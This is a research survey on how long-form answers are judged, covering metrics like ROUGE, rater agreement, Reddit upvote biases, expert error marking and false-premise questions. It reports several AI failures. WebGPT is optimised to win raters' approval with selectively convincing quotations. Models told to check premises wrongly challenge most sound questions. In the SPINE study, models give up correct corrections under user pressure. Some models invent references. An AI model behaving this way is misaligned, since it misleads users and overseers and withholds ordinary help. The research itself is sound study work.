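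| Method | Experts: all pairs | WebGPT: human vs. model | WebGPT: two models | Volunteers: human vs. model | Volunteers: two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| BLEURT | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Longformer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Pick the longer answer | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

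The experts agreed with each other on about 80% of pairs, and the WebGPT raters on 73%, so no metric could be expected to reach 100%. Even allowing for this disagreement, the reference-based scores fall far short. On the pairs where volunteers compared a human answer with a model's, all three scores did worse than a coin toss, while always choosing the human answer would have been correct 81% of the time.

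The figures for the experts are less certain because the sample is small. Xu and colleagues could apply the reference-based scores to only 109 of those pairs, since the history questions had no other human answer to serve as a reference. With 109 pairs, guessing would often score between 0.41 and 0.59. ROUGE-L and BERTScore fall inside that range, and BLEURT is slightly above it.

Picking the longer answer matched the experts' choice on 68% of the expert pairs, better than any of the reference-based scores. A version of GPT-3 that Xu and colleagues had trained on human choices reached 69%, a difference of about one pair. Length may have worked well here because experts often value completeness, and a complete answer tends to need more words. But length is unreliable. When WebGPT raters compared a human answer with a model's answer for coherence, they chose the longer one only 38% of the time.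 The length rule is useful mainly as a baseline, since there is no evidence that a metric that can't beat it measures anything more than length.

Metrics trained to recognize meaning were also inconsistent. On coherence, BERTScore matched the volunteers' choices for 69% of pairs of answers from two models, but for only 39% of pairs that included a human answer. Testing it only on model answers would have made it look more reliable than it was.

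### When evidence replaces the reference

QAFactEval, a metric designed for summaries, did better at the narrower task of checking whether evidence documents support an answer. It doesn't use a reference answer. One model turns phrases from the answer into questions, a second tries to answer them from the documents, and a third checks whether the replies match the original phrases. For example, if an answer says that starch makes bread firm, the first model might generate the question "What makes bread firm?" and the second might look for the reply in a document about staling.

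WebGPT raters compared the factuality of a human answer and a model's answer in 149 pairs. QAFactEval agreed with the raters on 69% of pairs, compared with 46% for ROUGE-L, 48% for BERTScore and 52% for BLEURT. The Longformer model with access to the documents agreed on 65%, but 149 pairs are too few to tell whether it or QAFactEval is better.

The raters judged whether the documents supported each answer, so this tested grounding more than factuality. QAFactEval also needs suitable documents. When one of two WebGPT answers was human-written, it picked the one people preferred overall 50% of the time, no better than guessing. When models wrote both, it did only slightly better, at 54%.

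### What reference answers are still good for

Fan and colleagues made a limited case for ROUGE. They acknowledged that most questions have several valid answers, but found the average score over a whole test set useful for ranking related models. Their results give some support for this. Their best generative model, trained on several tasks at once, scored 23.1 on ROUGE-L, compared with 22.8 for a standard version of the same design. Crowdworkers also preferred the multi-task model.

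A gap of 0.3 is hard to interpret, though, because a modest difference in length could produce it. Krishna and colleagues' system lost 0.5 points when they removed the last 40% of each answer. Averaging over thousands of questions cancels out random errors in the score, but not the advantage a system gets from consistently writing longer answers.

ROUGE-L is a very poor way to compare systems that work differently. Fan and colleagues' extractive model, which copied sentences from web pages, scored 17.5, while their two plain language models scored 20.5 and 23.1. But when people evaluated one of those language models, they judged it worse than every other system in at least 91% of comparisons. Its answer about jellyfish includes the lines "They can not move. They move." Fan and colleagues concluded that ROUGE can't be used to compare a system that copies text with one that generates it.

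A variant called ROUGE-20% worked better. A model receives the question, the support document and the first 80% of the reference answer, then writes the rest. The score compares its ending with the real one. Because the opening already sets the answer's approach, there are fewer valid ways to continue. The multi-task model scored 33.0, the standard version 28.6 and the language model 21.3. People ranked the three in the same order. But finishing someone else's explanation is easier than planning one, and the test doesn't work for systems that can only copy sentences.

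Even two settings of one model can be difficult to rank. Krishna and colleagues ran their system once with cautious word choices and once with more varied ones. The cautious setting scored higher on ROUGE-L (24.4 to 22.6). Volunteers more often judged that it answered the question better (41% to 30%), but they more often found the varied setting more coherent (50% to 27%). A developer who looked only at ROUGE-L would have missed the loss of coherence.

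A reference answer may be more useful with a better method of comparison. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) tested several methods against human verdicts on a collection of answers called DIVER-QA. ROUGE-L agreed with the human verdicts on 29% of the answers, and BERTScore and BLEURT each agreed on 49%. An entailment model, which checks whether one text follows from another, agreed on 84%, and adding simple word matching raised this to 85%. ROUGE-L scored low because it rejected nearly all the answers that people had accepted. A different passing mark would have changed its result, but its correlation with the human verdicts was also only 0.06, compared with 0.65 for the entailment model. These were yes-or-no verdicts, which are simpler than deciding which of two explanations is better. An entailment model would also reject Answer B if its only reference were the forum's reply.

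Despite these problems, researchers still use the older scores. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes an evaluation of systems that answer scientific questions. The main measures were ROUGE and BERTScore against hidden reference answers. The organizers also scored clarity and consistency, and checked whether each system cited the same documents as the reference. Rankings like these would be easier to interpret if they also listed the average length of each system's answers and the score for copying the question. Both take very little computation and would show how much of a system's lead could come from something other than a better explanation.

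## Can people reliably say which answer is better?

ROUGE-L looked unreliable because it disagreed with people's choices, but they found those choices difficult to make. Krishna and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers, mostly graduate students in computer science. For each question, volunteers saw two answers in random order and chose which answered it better, which was more coherent and which was more factually correct, with ties allowed on each. They could look things up, although the researchers suggested sticking to Wikipedia. Each pair of answers took about two minutes on average.

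In interviews afterwards, the volunteers said they often didn't know the topic well enough to tell whether an answer was correct. They also found long answers tiring to compare, especially if only part of an answer was right. For example, one of the system's answers tries to explain why the first second seems to last longer when you glance at a clock. It correctly names the effect, chronostasis, but then confuses a clock's second hand with the second of two hands and ends by comparing the illusion to not noticing your own nose. A volunteer would have to decide how much credit to give the answer for the correct term.

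A close result can mean that the answers are equally good or that volunteers can't tell which are better. When the researchers gave their system random Wikipedia pages, volunteers preferred the resulting answers 33% of the time and the original ones 40% of the time, and called the rest ties. The researchers concluded that the system was ignoring the pages, but volunteers who couldn't tell good answers from bad ones would have produced similar numbers. A preference also doesn't show whether either answer is good, and volunteers reported that in some pairs both were very poor.

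### Giving raters the evidence

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, tried to make answers easier to judge for people who don't know the topic. Their system, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, searches the web, collects quotations and writes an answer that cites them. Raters then judge whether the quotations support the answer instead of researching the topic themselves.

A rater first checks that the question makes sense. They read one answer, rate how trustworthy its sources are, and mark each claim for how well supported and how relevant it is. They do the same for the other answer, then compare the two on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence, and give an overall rating. Under the instructions, whether an answer contains unsupported information counts most, followed by whether it deals with the core question.

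The full procedure took about ten minutes per pair, five times as long as Krishna and colleagues' volunteers spent. The 56 raters were contractors, usually with at least an undergraduate degree, who had passed a paid trial. They agreed 73% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of two raters called a tie. If chance agreement is about 50%, that is a kappa of roughly 0.46. For most of the project, the researchers required the full procedure on only 10% of comparisons. On the rest, raters could give only an overall rating, so some of the preferences may not reflect a claim-by-claim check.

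Nakano and colleagues tested their best model on ELI5 questions in two ways. Raters preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators, who had used the same browsing tool, 56% of the time. They preferred its answers to the top-voted Reddit reply 69% of the time. (Both figures count a tie as half a win. Counted the same way, Krishna and colleagues' system won 23% of its comparisons with human replies.)

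The 69% figure comes from a test that left out the references, which were supposed to make judging easier. Reddit replies rarely cite sources, so the researchers removed the citations from WebGPT's answers to make the comparison fairer. They also hired new raters and gave them only brief instructions, which included using a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious.

Nakano and colleagues considered the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful, for four reasons:

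- Raters struggle to check facts without references, even if they can search the web.
- Brief instructions make it hard to know what criteria the raters applied.
- WebGPT and Reddit users write in different styles, so raters may recognize which answer is which. Some Reddit replies also contained links, and raters who followed the instruction not to open them may have thought less of those replies.
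- People use the ELI5 forum to get original, simplified explanations, which the researchers didn't want raters to reward. Many questions also receive only a few low-effort replies.

The last point means that a forum reply could lose partly because it was simple, which is what the person had asked for.

The comparison with demonstrators also has a weakness. The model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a second model, trained on earlier raters' choices, picked the one it predicted raters would prefer. The demonstrators wrote one answer and had no such help. The 56% win rate therefore shows that the system was good at getting these raters' approval, which is only partly a measure of how well it explains things.

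### Checking support instead of truth

WebGPT's raters counted a claim as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge, so a widely held false belief could count as supported. Many people think that bread goes stale only by drying out, so a rater might accept Answer A's explanation without a source. Answer B's less familiar claim about starch would need one. If neither answer had references, a rater who carefully followed the instructions could choose the less accurate answer.

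References don't fully solve this, because a system can quote a page that is wrong. In an example from Nakano and colleagues, WebGPT was asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish. It replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought", which it had taken from an unreliable source. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. They also warn that their method encourages a system to pick quotations that raters will find convincing, even if these misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

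The researchers accepted this drawback because people can judge whether a claim is supported more consistently than whether it is true. They believed that WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3 on ELI5 questions but did not test this directly because raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations.

### Asking people who know the subject

Xu and colleagues hired experts instead. Of the 35 candidates who took a paid trial, 13 qualified and agreed to continue. All had at least a bachelor's degree in their field and had worked in it, for example as teachers. They judged 140 pairs of answers, 20 in each of seven fields. In 75 pairs, one answer came from GPT-3 and the other was a highly upvoted human reply. The remaining 65 pairs each contained two human replies, one with more votes than the other.

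The experts chose the better answer, said whether the choice was difficult, and explained their decision in a paragraph. Some fields had two or three experts, so this produced 260 judgments, which cost $3.25 each.

| Field | Experts | Preferred GPT-3 to the human reply | Preferred the human reply with more votes | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 53.3% | 76.7% | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 65% | 50% | 0.50 |
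| Chemistry | 1 | 50% | 70% | – |
| Economics | 2 | 90% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 90% | 60% | – |
| Technology | 1 | 60% | 40% | – |
| History | 3 | 24.4% | 80% | 0.65 |
| Average of fields | | 61.8% | 62.4% | |

The average preference for GPT-3 gives every field equal weight, although history experts made 45 of the 145 judgments and chose GPT-3 much less often than the other experts did. Across all 145 judgments, experts chose GPT-3 only 54% of the time. Outside history, they chose it in 67 of 100 judgments.

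History was different partly because GPT-3's answers were compared with stronger human answers. These came from r/AskHistorians, a strictly moderated forum that expects answers to cite sources. They averaged 356 words, while GPT-3's averaged 85. Whether experts prefer the model's answers therefore depends heavily on which human answers they are compared with.

Agreement between experts was mostly moderate. Each kappa comes from only 20 questions, so the differences between fields are less informative than they look. With two experts, one more disagreement lowers kappa by about 0.1, which is the gap between physics and economics. Chemistry, law and technology had one expert each, so we can't tell whether another expert would have made the same choices.

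### What experts and non-experts mention

To learn why the experts and WebGPT's raters chose the answers they did, Xu and colleagues examined 50 written explanations from each group. They noted which of nine aspects each explanation mentioned and which aspects decided the choice. The nine were factuality, completeness, relevance, ease of understanding, structure, grammar, use of examples, specificity and conciseness.

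Experts mentioned factuality 36 times, and WebGPT's raters mentioned it 20 times. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and 6 times for the raters. The raters were much more likely than experts to base their choice on whether an answer was concise or gave specific details, which people can judge without knowing the subject. Both groups most often based their choice on how easy an answer was to understand.

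These counts probably exaggerate the difference between the groups. The experts' form asked whether each answer contained factual errors and told them to quote and explain any they found. WebGPT's raters could skip the explanation, and those who wrote one used 46 words on average, compared with the experts' 174, so they had less room to mention anything. The two groups also judged different questions and systems. When WebGPT's raters did write about factuality, they often meant whether an answer's sources supported its claims. One criticized an answer for a claim about chemical bonds "which its sources don't state".

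Expertise also doesn't guarantee a sound judgment. Someone asked why men go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. GPT-3 answered that the hair on top is more sensitive to a hormone and that the hair elsewhere gets less sun. The human answer offered only one theory, about tension in the scalp. An expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it covered both "hormonal and environmental causes", yet attributed 95% of cases to an inherited condition that neither answer properly explained. The claim about sun made GPT-3's answer look more complete, but it isn't clear that it made the answer better.

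### Using upvotes instead

Forum votes are free and number in the millions, but they often don't match expert preferences. When experts in Xu and colleagues' study compared two human replies, they chose the one with more votes in only 74 of 115 judgments (64%).

Vote counts favor early replies, which have longer to collect votes. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) used a language model to score comments on Reddit mental-health forums. Comments posted in the first half hour scored lower on all eight measures of quality than those posted in the next half hour, yet earlier comments tended to receive more votes. People may value speed more when seeking support than when seeking an explanation, but early replies on the ELI5 forum have the same head start.

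Votes also influence later votes. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly chose Reddit comments to upvote, downvote or leave alone. The upvoted comments ended with higher scores than those left alone, and the downvoted ones ended with lower scores. The effect faded if the researchers waited half an hour or more before voting. A few early readers can therefore affect which reply becomes ELI5's reference answer.

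The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums, including about 21,700 pairs from the ELI5 forum. Comments posted earlier have more time to collect votes. To reduce this advantage, Stanford researchers included a pair only if the later comment had the higher score, and they infer that readers preferred that comment. They discarded pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher, because the reason could be either quality or exposure.

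A larger version, SHP-2, applies the same rule to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Jahan and colleagues, who used it as their largest source, report that it has about 4.8 million responses in 129 subject areas. In one example, an academic asks what to say if an author asks whether they anonymously reviewed a paper. One answer has a score of 2. Another, posted more than six hours later, has a score of 5, so SHP-2 labels it the preferred answer by a margin of three votes.

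The timing rule makes a large difference to whether models can learn SHP's labels. In *Any Discussion in the original paper*, a Hugging Face thread, one of SHP's creators explains that the team first treated the higher-scoring comment in every pair as the better one. The language models they tested couldn't learn to predict these labels. The easiest pairs to predict were all ones where the higher-scoring comment was posted later, and the labels became learnable once the team kept only those pairs. ELI5 doesn't adjust for posting time when choosing reference answers.

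The rule doesn't remove every bias. rayhou (2023) asked in *Is sorting method considered during data collection?* how the dataset deals with Reddit showing popular comments first. The Stanford team replied that a later comment must have overcome this disadvantage at some point to end up ahead. They conceded that early voters still have more influence, because they determine which comment gets the extra exposure. The rule also removes every case in which the best answer came first. A model trained on the remaining pairs might learn to recognize late replies, for example from their references to earlier comments.

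Even a perfect record of readers' preferences wouldn't show which answers are true. Stanford warns that the preferred comment in SHP isn't necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources. Jahan and colleagues tested which qualities best predict preferences in a sample of about 5,000 pairs, around 70% of them from SHP-2. Coherence and completeness were the strongest predictors, while factuality had only a moderate influence. They used automatic tools to score these qualities, so the weaker result for factuality may partly reflect how hard it is to measure. Another possible explanation is that most voters can't check the facts.

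### Is disagreement noise or a difference in values?

Researchers can treat disagreement between raters as error or as a sign that people want different things from an explanation. The rate of agreement alone can't show which is right. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

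agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

WebGPT's 73% agreement would mean that each rater is right about 84% of the time, and the 80% agreement among Xu and colleagues' experts would mean that each expert is right about 89% of the time. If this is what is happening, hiring more raters helps, because a majority vote of three raters who are each right 84% of the time would be right 93% of the time.

Readers can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. If 84% of readers prefer simple explanations and 16% prefer precise ones, two readers would again agree 73% of the time on pairs where one answer is simpler and the other more precise. Hiring more raters would then only show more reliably which preference is more common.

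Xu and colleagues argue that experts can disagree without either one judging badly, because an overall preference forces them to weigh different qualities against each other. In one case, two physics experts compared explanations of how a speaker produces many frequencies at once. One answer used colliding ocean waves as an analogy. The first expert rejected it because ocean waves move differently from sound waves, while the second chose it because the analogy made the idea easier to understand. They might well have agreed if asked separately which answer was more accurate and which was clearer.

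Other evidence points to error as a source of disagreement. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts judged whether answers stated particular claims. This shouldn't depend much on taste, yet their agreement, measured by alpha, was only 0.53. Training doesn't remove all the disagreement either. *LFQA-E* (2024) describes a benchmark whose annotators had studied relevant subjects and had to reach 90% consistency on a practice set. They compared answers with a reference, focusing on factuality and completeness, and could declare a tie. The human baseline on the benchmark was still only 76.5%.

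People also miss factual errors that they would presumably care about. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested human annotators and AI agents with checking tools on pairs of long answers for which the researchers had established the correct choice. The humans made that choice less often than the agents. The paper suggests time pressure and fatigue as possible reasons, and cites earlier evidence that an assertive tone can distort how many errors people notice. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public compares chatbots, warns that longer or more confident answers may win votes even if their information is no better. It did not measure this effect.

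Ratings of news summaries provide the clearest recent evidence that two groups can judge differently without being careless. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalyzes the ratings that three experts and five crowdworkers gave to 1,600 summaries. The two groups' average ratings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The crowdworkers were not rating at random, since each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four.

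The two groups apparently responded to different things. The choice of system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but almost none in the crowdworkers', which depended more on the news article being summarized. The crowdworkers' ratings were consistent, but they hardly varied between systems, so they can't show which system is better. Hiring more crowdworkers would make their average more stable but wouldn't bring it closer to the experts'.

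Narayanan could not identify the cause of the gap between experts and crowdworkers. The experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once without seeing anyone else's scores, so the gap may come from the procedure as well as from expertise. Long answers also require more subject knowledge than news summaries, so the gap may be a different size for them. Smaller differences in expertise can matter too. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that specialists and people with related expertise graded long answers differently.

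Asking separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity would help distinguish error from differences in values. If two people agree on each quality but choose different answers overall, they are probably weighing the qualities differently. If they disagree about whether a claim is true, at least one of them is wrong or the claim is vague. Researchers could also show each person the same pair again some weeks later. Someone who reverses their choice probably had no firm preference.

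Separate questions may still miss part of what people value. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict choices such as votes on mathematics and programming answers. Models that read the full text predicted these choices better than models that saw only scores on explicit criteria. For mathematics, the criteria missed 8% to 26% of the predictable preference, depending on the task. The researchers tried to rule out irrelevant cues, such as when someone posted an answer, but they don't claim that the whole gap reflects knowledge people can't put into words.

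## What errors do experts find when they mark an answer line by line?

In error marking, a grader highlights each faulty passage, names the type of error and gives a reason. This shows what is wrong with an answer, which an overall preference does not. Researchers in machine translation already graded this way, and Sachdeva and colleagues brought the method to long-form answers. Their dataset, HaluQuestQA, covers 698 questions and contains about 1,800 marked passages.

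The researchers hired three experts in each of seven fields, all native English speakers aged 22 to 32 with a degree in the field. For each question from the ELI5 forum, an expert saw the top-voted reply and an answer from GPT-4, in random order. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to match the length of the human reply, and answers averaged about 100 words. The experts spent 15 to 20 minutes on each question, and the whole study cost about £3,000.

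### Five types of error

| Type | What the expert marks | Example | Expert's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question misconception | A false assumption in the question | Films run at 24 frames per second, so why do games look bad below 60? | Most games run smoothly at 30 to 60 |
| Factuality | A false statement | A reply about nuclear weapons calls uranium fairly rare | Uranium is not a rare element |
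| Relevance | Material that doesn't help answer the question | A reply about how publishers prevent e-book piracy says few people want pirated e-books | This explains why piracy is uncommon, not how publishers prevent it |
| Completeness | Missing detail or information | A reply comparing copyright and trademark says that copyright "protects content" | Copyright covers more than music and lyrics |
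| References | An unhelpful example, analogy or link | A reply compares the extra data on an internet connection to the weight of an envelope | The example doesn't make the point clear |

Some of these markings are debatable. The copyright reply goes on to say that copyright also covers images, such as an album cover. The envelope analogy is reasonable, since data sent over a network does carry addressing information that takes up space. The HaluQuestQA instructions use colliding ocean waves as an example of a helpful analogy, although one physics expert had rejected that analogy in the 2023 study.

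The error types also overlap. GPT-4 wrote that artificial ingredients in diet soda can contribute to poor health. An expert marked this as incomplete, but explained that such ingredients don't necessarily harm health, which is an objection to the claim's truth.

### Turning marks into scores

Sachdeva and colleagues score factuality, relevance and completeness separately, using the same formula for each:

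score = 1 − (sentences with that type of error ÷ sentences in the answer)

For references, the formula is:

score = 1 − (unhelpful references ÷ references in the answer)

A question scores 1 if it contains no misconception and 0 if it contains any. The overall score adds the other four scores to the expert's preference (1 for the preferred answer, 0 for the other) and rescales the total to between 0 and 1. It leaves out the question score because a misconception in the question isn't an error in the answer.

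Suppose an answer has eight sentences, of which one is false, four are incomplete and none is irrelevant, and one of its two examples is unhelpful. It scores 0.875 for factuality, 1 for relevance, 0.5 for completeness and 0.5 for references. Assuming rescaling means dividing by five, its overall score is 0.78 if the expert preferred it and 0.58 otherwise. GPT-4 had the higher overall score in every field, but the experts' preferences alone would give it an average lead of 0.12.

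Omissions are hard to score because there is no faulty passage to highlight, so experts could mark the whole answer instead. One expert did this when GPT-4 compared taking out a mortgage with paying cash and left out most of the disadvantages. When the researchers later prepared this answer as training data, they labeled all eight sentences incomplete. If the answer were scored the same way, that one omission would reduce its completeness score to zero, whereas one false sentence would lower its factuality score by an eighth.

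### What the experts found

Human and GPT-4 answers both scored high on factuality and relevance but low on completeness and references. GPT-4 sometimes invented web links, while the human writers tended to wander off topic.

Completeness scores are low partly because an answer of about 100 words has to leave things out, so an expert can almost always ask for more. One forum reply said that electric heaters turn all the power they use into heat. The expert commented that the answer didn't justify this claim well enough and would be more complete if it explained the mechanism.

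High factuality scores show only that experts noticed few false statements. Such errors can be small. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a dataset of Arabic answers, reports 2,419 false passages with a median length of six words, often inside otherwise plausible answers. Experts may also overlook errors they aren't looking for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts graded answers to scholarly questions. At most three mentioned any one type of hallucination unprompted, but five found made-up citation details when given a list of types to check.

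A fixed list of error types can lead graders to overlook errors it leaves out. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) instead derives its types from the marked errors of AI systems that carry out research. A model explained each error in its own words, then grouped the explanations into types, which the researchers checked by hand.

### How far the experts agreed

| Field | Questions | Preferred GPT-4 | Krippendorff's alpha |
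|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 94 | 67% | 0.01 |
| Chemistry | 96 | 78% | 0.20 |
| Biology | 110 | 75% | 0.36 |
| Technology | 110 | 84% | 0.53 |
| Economics | 110 | 86% | 0.31 |
| History | 92 | 91% | 0.52 |
| Law | 86 | 84% | 0.59 |
| Average of fields | | 80.7% | 0.36 |

The alpha values measure agreement on which answer was better overall, not on the marked errors. They come from about 15% of the questions, or roughly 15 per field, so the differences between fields are uncertain. Sachdeva and colleagues give no comparable figure for the markings, so it is unclear whether a second expert would have highlighted the same passages.

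An average agreement of 0.36 is high enough to support a broad finding, such as that these experts usually preferred GPT-4, but too low to trust one expert's verdict on one pair of answers. In the extreme case, physics, experts chose GPT-4 two-thirds of the time but agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict. This could happen if each expert generally leaned toward GPT-4's style but they had no shared view of which particular answers were better.

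History experts preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones 91% of the time, whereas those in the 2023 study usually preferred human answers to GPT-3's. Besides the model, the source of the human answers also changed, from r/AskHistorians to the less strict ELI5 forum.

### Using the marks to improve answers

Sachdeva and colleagues used the completeness markings to train a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as a feedback model. The model labels each sentence complete or incomplete and explains what is missing. They had 509 examples and kept a tenth for testing.

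The trained model marked exactly the same sentences as the expert 37% of the time, compared with 24% before training. It marked a neighboring sentence 24% of the time and an unrelated one 39% of the time. Weighted accuracy, which gives full credit for exact matches, half for neighboring sentences and a tenth for unrelated ones, rose from 34% to 53%. A model that marked only unrelated sentences would still score 10%.

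The model also learned to cite web pages, as the experts did, but it invented references in about 20% of test cases. Generating 20 versions of the feedback and keeping the most consistent one halved this rate.

In the next step, called error-informed refinement, a second model receives the question, the answer and the feedback, then rewrites the answer. The researchers checked the results with TIGERScore, a model trained to find errors in text. On ELI5, it found errors in these shares of answers:

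| Answer | Share with an error |
|---|---|
| Original reply | 22.9% |
| New answer written by the model from scratch | 9.6% |
| Rewrite after a request to improve the answer | 10.1% |
| Rewrite after a request for a more complete and accurate answer | 6.1% |
| Rewrite using the feedback model | 3.8% |

Detailed feedback helped, but most of the gain came from having a model rewrite the answer at all. On the HaluQuestQA test set of about 51 answers, errors appeared in 0.65% of rewrites guided by the feedback model and 2.6% of those guided by the experts' own feedback, a difference of only one answer.

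Three people then compared refined answers with the originals and preferred the refined ones 84% of the time. That figure averages three datasets: 100% on ELI5, 92% on HaluQuestQA and 60% on ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factoid questions with long answers. Agreement on these preferences averaged only 0.31, though it was 0.83 on which answer was more comprehensive. The three people didn't compare the refined answers with rewrites from the simpler requests, so the 84% doesn't show that locating the errors helped.

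### When the mistake is in the question

A false presupposition is something untrue that a question takes for granted. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) studied 8,466 questions posted on the ELI5 forum in 2018 and 2019. Two annotators read each question with its top-voted reply and decided whether the reply exposed a false presupposition, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators found a false presupposition in 26% of the questions and wrote it down with a correction.

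The researchers sorted 50 of these questions by type:

| What is false | Share | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What something does | 30% | How do power plants store current? | They don't store it |
| A property | 22% | How do martial artists punch cement blocks without breaking a hand? | The blocks are weak |
| A relationship between facts | 22% | If every action has an equal and opposite reaction, why doesn't everything cancel out? | The two forces act on different objects |
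| A statement within the question | 14% | If water must reach 100 degrees to become steam, why don't saunas burn people? | Water vapor exists at many temperatures |
| The existence of something | 6% | What uses the part of a hard disk that we can't use? | There is no such part |
| A rule with exceptions | 4% | How do insects survive winter with such short lives? | Some live longer |

The remaining 2% was a labeling error. Some of these premises are easy to spot because the question states them, but others are only implied, and the person asking might deny having assumed them.

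CREPE sets two tasks. In the first, a system decides whether a question contains a false presupposition. The score is macro-F1, which calculates F1 separately for questions with and without one and averages the two:

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 42.9 |
| Trained model, question only | 66.9 |
| Best system using Wikipedia passages | 67.1 |
| Trained model, question and top-voted reply | 75.6 |
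| Person searching the web | 70.9 |
| Person with the top-voted reply | 85.1 |

Searching Wikipedia hardly helped, largely because the systems didn't find the right passages. People who didn't have the reply also struggled, and 43% of their 44 errors came from genuine disagreement about what the question meant or whether its premise needed correcting.

In the second task, a system writes out the false presupposition and corrects it. People rated the corrections from 0 to 3. The human-written ones averaged 2.7, those from the best system that could read the forum reply averaged 1.9, and those from systems that couldn't read it averaged 0.6. Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the question about equal and opposite reactions. Its replies discussed Newton's laws, but none explained that the two forces act on different objects.

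These results depend on the top-voted reply being right. The reply to the hard-disk question correctly explains that manufacturers and computers use different units, but it gives a terabyte as 0.93 tebibytes instead of 0.91. A false premise that all the forum's users believed would also go unnoticed.

### Why a true answer can still mislead

Suppose someone asks what uses the missing 70 gigabytes on a one-terabyte disk, and a model replies that computers reserve space for file records and recovery tools. Many computers do, but the answer leaves the person believing that 70 gigabytes are missing. The disk only appears smaller because its label and the computer use different units.

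The false claim is in the question, so checking each claim in the reply would not reveal it. A grader has to check the question first, then whether the answer corrects it. Yu and colleagues follow Kaplan's 1978 linguistic argument that an adequate reply to such a question denies its false presupposition. A good explanation would usually also say why the disk appears smaller.

### Why estimates of false premises differ

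Xu and colleagues found in a 2022 study of sentence roles that about 10% of ELI5 replies rejected a presupposition in the question. In CREPE, Yu and colleagues reported a figure of over 25%, although both studies relied on forum replies to identify false presuppositions. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to partial rejections, which they counted and Xu and colleagues did not.

Sachdeva and colleagues report misconceptions in about 40% of technology and economics questions. Their experts judged the questions themselves, whether or not an answer pointed out a misconception, and some applied a strict standard. One marked "How is GPS free?" as a misconception because US taxpayers fund the system, though the asker may have wanted to know who pays for it.

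The source of the questions matters too. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found false presuppositions in about 13% of 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be from about 7% to 21%.

### How newer models handle false premises

Results also depend on what counts as correcting a false premise. Under a grading prompt reproduced in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), an answer passes if it challenges the premise explicitly or implicitly. Wang and colleagues score answers from 1 (ignores or reinforces the false premise) to 5 (clearly rejects it and explains why). An answer that only hints at the problem could pass under the grading prompt but score 2 on Wang and colleagues' scale.

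On the second scale, Gemini 3 Flash fully corrected 70% of CREPE's false premises and ignored or reinforced 26%. The same model graded the answers, though Wang and colleagues found that its scores agreed well with those of three graduate students. *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that recent models easily handle some older sets of false-premise questions, so the subtler false premises in real forum users' questions may be a harder test.

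Reasoning before answering helps only a little. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into more and less forceful questions and requests. Reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. On the most forceful requests, which demanded an article with evidence for the claim, the failure rate was 37% to 70%. Those requests test whether a model will contradict a user as much as whether it can spot a mistake.

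Telling a model to look for false premises can make it challenge sound questions. With one such method and web search, Gemini 3 Flash fully corrected 83% of the false premises in CREPE. But it wrongly challenged most of the sound questions and answered only 21% of them normally, compared with 100% without special instructions. If 13% of questions have false premises, its average score falls from about 4.9 to 2.6 out of 5. A test containing only questions with false premises would have shown the improvement but not this decline.

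Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found the same problem in smaller models. When told to check premises, the models challenged 57% of sound questions. Their confidence in an answer barely helped distinguish sound questions from faulty ones. Signals inside the models were somewhat more useful, and using them to decide when to check the premise tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

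A model may also abandon a correction if the user objects. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, gave four commercial models 100 CREPE questions, then had another model play a user who kept insisting on the false premise. The table shows how many conversations had failed by each point, either because the first reply lacked the correction or because the model later endorsed the premise:

| Model | First reply | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
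|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

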